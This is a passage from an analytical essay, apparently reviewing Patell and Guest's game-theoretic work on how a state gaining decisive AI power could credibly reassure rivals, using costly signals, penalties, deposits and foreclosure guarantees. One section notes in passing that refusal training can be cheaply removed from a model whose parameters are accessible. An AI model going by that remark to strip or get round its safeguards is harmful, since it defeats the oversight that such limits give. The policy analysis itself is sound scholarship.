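3. If B hasn't attacked, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it. Trampling B is worth V to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and B loses L, which is more than c. If A refrains, both get 0, apart from any cost of the signal.

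Let c be 10, V be 50 and L be 100. Suppose B will hold off only if A bears a sunk cost. A restrained A would accept a cost of up to c, or 10, to avoid the war. An aggressive A would accept up to c + V, or 60, because it would both avoid the war and get to exploit B. An aggressive state can therefore copy any sacrifice that a restrained one would make. Installment costs fail to reassure B for the same reason. This is the reverse of Kydd's two-round model, where security seekers could always accept a slightly larger risk than aggressive types.

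Tying hands works differently, because A pays only if it tramples B. An aggressive A will keep its promise if

m ≥ V,

so the penalty in the example must be at least 50. Both types then make the promise and both keep it. B never learns which type it faces and doesn't need to, because the penalty has solved the commitment problem without solving the information problem. The same condition applies to reducible costs, although A would also lose its deposit if B attacked anyway.

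Patell and Guest call the underlying difficulty the power shift problem. A signal has to work in a future where the United States is far stronger and richer, and a penalty that looks severe today may look trivial then.

An entry fee can be useful alongside a penalty when the gain from cheating is smaller. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, models states joining an institution and assumes that reliable states value cooperation more than unreliable ones do. Suppose cooperation is worth 6 to a reliable state and 2 to an unreliable one, and cheating brings 9 minus a penalty of 5, or 4. The penalty deters only reliable states, but an entry fee between 4 and 6 keeps the unreliable ones out, because it exceeds what they would gain by joining and cheating. If cheating brought 50 before the penalty, even a reliable state would cheat unless the penalty was at least 44. When the prize is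 decisive, then, an entry fee can do little unless the penalty is almost as large as the prize.

### Where a large enough penalty might come from

Retaliation can't supply the penalty if the winner is too powerful for anyone to punish. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace. Tit-for-tat doesn't help them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the one who wrongly trusts the other may be killed and so unable to retaliate.

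Public opinion is a weak substitute. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. They cite a 2025 survey experiment that found the threat of reputational damage could make assurances credible, but the experiments Yoder reports were less encouraging. Formal alliances aren't fully reliable either. Martin cites a finding that members break their commitments in wartime about 25% of the time.

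Giving Congress more control over first strikes would make them somewhat harder politically, but the law would have to cover new kinds of attack. Patell and Guest point to a 2014 bill whose definition of significant armed conflict covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and end within a week, so such a definition might not cover it.

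A deposit would create a material penalty. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it trampled anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This avoids setting a return date for the deposit, since an aggressive government could wait until that date to act. Making the deposit large enough is still hard, because sums that matter now may not matter to a country with powerful AI. Patell and Guest suggest depositing prized historical artifacts, which AI couldn't make more abundant. A government strong enough to trample its rivals might also take the deposit back by force, unless the host destroyed it first.

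Patell and Guest also propose a system that would automatically cut the power to crucial American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a similar automatic penalty, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. But a false alarm from the sensors could be disastrous, and a rival would have reason to fake one. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept measures like these today.

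### When leaders or their aims change

A signal may accurately describe a government that is no longer in office when the advantage arrives. The same leaders may also want more as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Let p be the probability that a restrained A becomes aggressive before the last step and then tramples B. B will hold off only if

p ≤ c ÷ L,

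which is 10% in the example. A 3% chance of such a change each year would exceed that within four years.

In the paper's appendix, a change of government can break the tied-hands equilibrium, but this happens only if the new leaders' gain from trampling exceeds the penalty. A penalty of 50 that restrains today's aggressive type would also restrain a peaceful government that later turned into that type, but not new leaders who valued dominance at 80. Penalties therefore offer some protection against a change of government, unlike signals that only reveal the current government's motives.

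Some of the proposed practical measures are more exposed to this problem than others. If a state appoints officials with a record of respecting sovereignty, a rival learns little about their successors, or about how the same officials would behave with unprecedented power. Continued diplomacy can at least provide new evidence as governments change, although much of it is cheap talk.

### Removing the option of attack

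Changes of leadership would matter much less if the United States could make itself unable to dominate anyone. Patell and Guest call measures that would do this foreclosure guarantees. Developers might remove from AI systems the capabilities an attack would need, such as designing new weapons or conducting devastating cyberattacks, or train the systems to refuse to use those capabilities even when the government asks.

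A rival would have to believe that every American system it knew about had these limits, and that there were no secret ones. Checking for secret systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States, which raises the conflict between inspection and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. One successful inspection would not be enough, because anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo the usual training that makes it refuse requests.

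The limits would also have to cover what AI helps invent. A system that refused to design weapons could still contribute to research that made them possible, and blocking all such research would lose much of AI's benefit. If AI systems helped build their successors, each generation would have to pass the limits on to the next. Patell and Guest warn that a method for making an AI's principles permanent could also preserve bad ones and would make it harder to correct a system that had gone wrong.

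Limits on weapons might be easier. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. It would have to detect whether an attack had happened, and both its owner and the enemy would have reason to feed it false data. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would need to detect only its own location. Such limits would reassure the rival only if they covered enough of the arsenal. They wouldn't have to be perfect, because a first strike that would probably fail is much less tempting.

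### How much reassurance a doubtful rival needs

So far we have assumed that B is certain A will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest argue that a real rival would probably be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it against others. Each doubt makes a preventive attack less attractive.

In the game, B attacks if its overall chance of being trampled is above 10%. If B is certain that A will gain the advantage, it can tolerate no more than a 10% chance that A would use it. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that the advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that A would gain it if so, B can tolerate a 40% chance that A would use it. The signals then need to provide much less reassurance. They might also need to last only a short time if B expects to catch up later.

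This is the most persuasive part of their case, although it depends on how bad B thinks trampling would be. If L were 1,000 instead of 100, B would attack once the overall risk passed 1%. Doubts about whether decisive power is possible may also fade as AI improves, so measures that are enough now may not be enough later. Some of the measures could make those doubts fade faster. Patell and Guest acknowledge that new rules for secret AI-derived weapons might lead others to think such weapons were on the way, much as a safety warning can reveal progress in Ding's model.

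### Reassurance while power is shifting

Research on ordinary shifts of power is divided about how well costly signals work. Yoder and Haynes cite models in which reassurance remains feasible as power shifts. Haynes (2019) finds in *A Question of Costliness* that reassurance is harder when the receiver doesn't know how patient the sender is.

Restraint is weaker evidence that a state is peaceful when aggressive states are willing to wait, because they hold back too. Suppose B's trust in A, meaning the probability it assigns to A being peaceful, is 0.5. If every aggressive state would seize what it could immediately, seeing A hold back would raise B's trust to 1. If half of aggressive states would wait, trust would rise only to 0.67, and if nine in ten would wait, only to 0.53. A larger future prize gives more aggressive states a reason to wait.

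The size of the prize also determines whether a signal like Kydd's can work. With the payoffs used earlier, if an aggressive type can gain G in the second round by exploiting its rival, some first-round stakes can separate the types only if trust is at least

1/2 − 1/G.

This was one sixth in the earlier example, where G was 3, but it is 40% when G is 10, and a first step small enough to be safe would no longer be convincing. With trust at 45%, the first round's stakes would have to be between 4.5 and 9 times those of the second. At 50%, a security seeker would hold back without any signal. A moderate shift in power leaves room for a convincing signal but a decisive one leaves very little, so the optimistic results are compatible with Patell and Guest's pessimism.

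### Promising not to use AI and promising to slow down

Patell and Guest explicitly exclude agreements not to develop superintelligence from their strategy. The United States could follow all their advice while advancing at full speed. A rival that believed the promise would have less reason to fear conquest but just as much reason to fear an accident. It would also have learned nothing about whether the United States was willing to slow down.

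The two promises are also hardest to keep at different times. A promise about use has to hold when the winner is strongest and nobody can respond, whereas a promise to slow down has to hold from month to month, while the other side may still be able to restart its own programme. The penalty for breaking the promise to slow down can therefore be smaller, because it only has to outweigh what a cheater could gain before the other side found out and caught up. This difference disappears if the other side would find out too late to catch up.

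Much of the analysis of signals applies both to a promise to slow down and to a promise about sovereignty. A government that intended to race later could imitate a short delay, just as an aggressive state can imitate a sunk cost. New leaders could abandon either promise as easily, although a rival with good monitoring would see them abandon a slowdown. A deposit of chips abroad could back either promise, but it might suit a slowdown better because the host could cut off access at the first serious breach instead of waiting for an attack.

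Each promise could also make the other easier to keep. Slower development makes the shift in power less abrupt, which reduces the commitment problem in Powell's model. Credible promises not to mistreat the loser would make losing less harmful, which in Roussel and colleagues' model makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. But instead of slowing down, a government that wanted to race might only promise to use its power with restraint, since a promise backed only by a penalty for breaking it would not hurt the government unless it won and broke its word.
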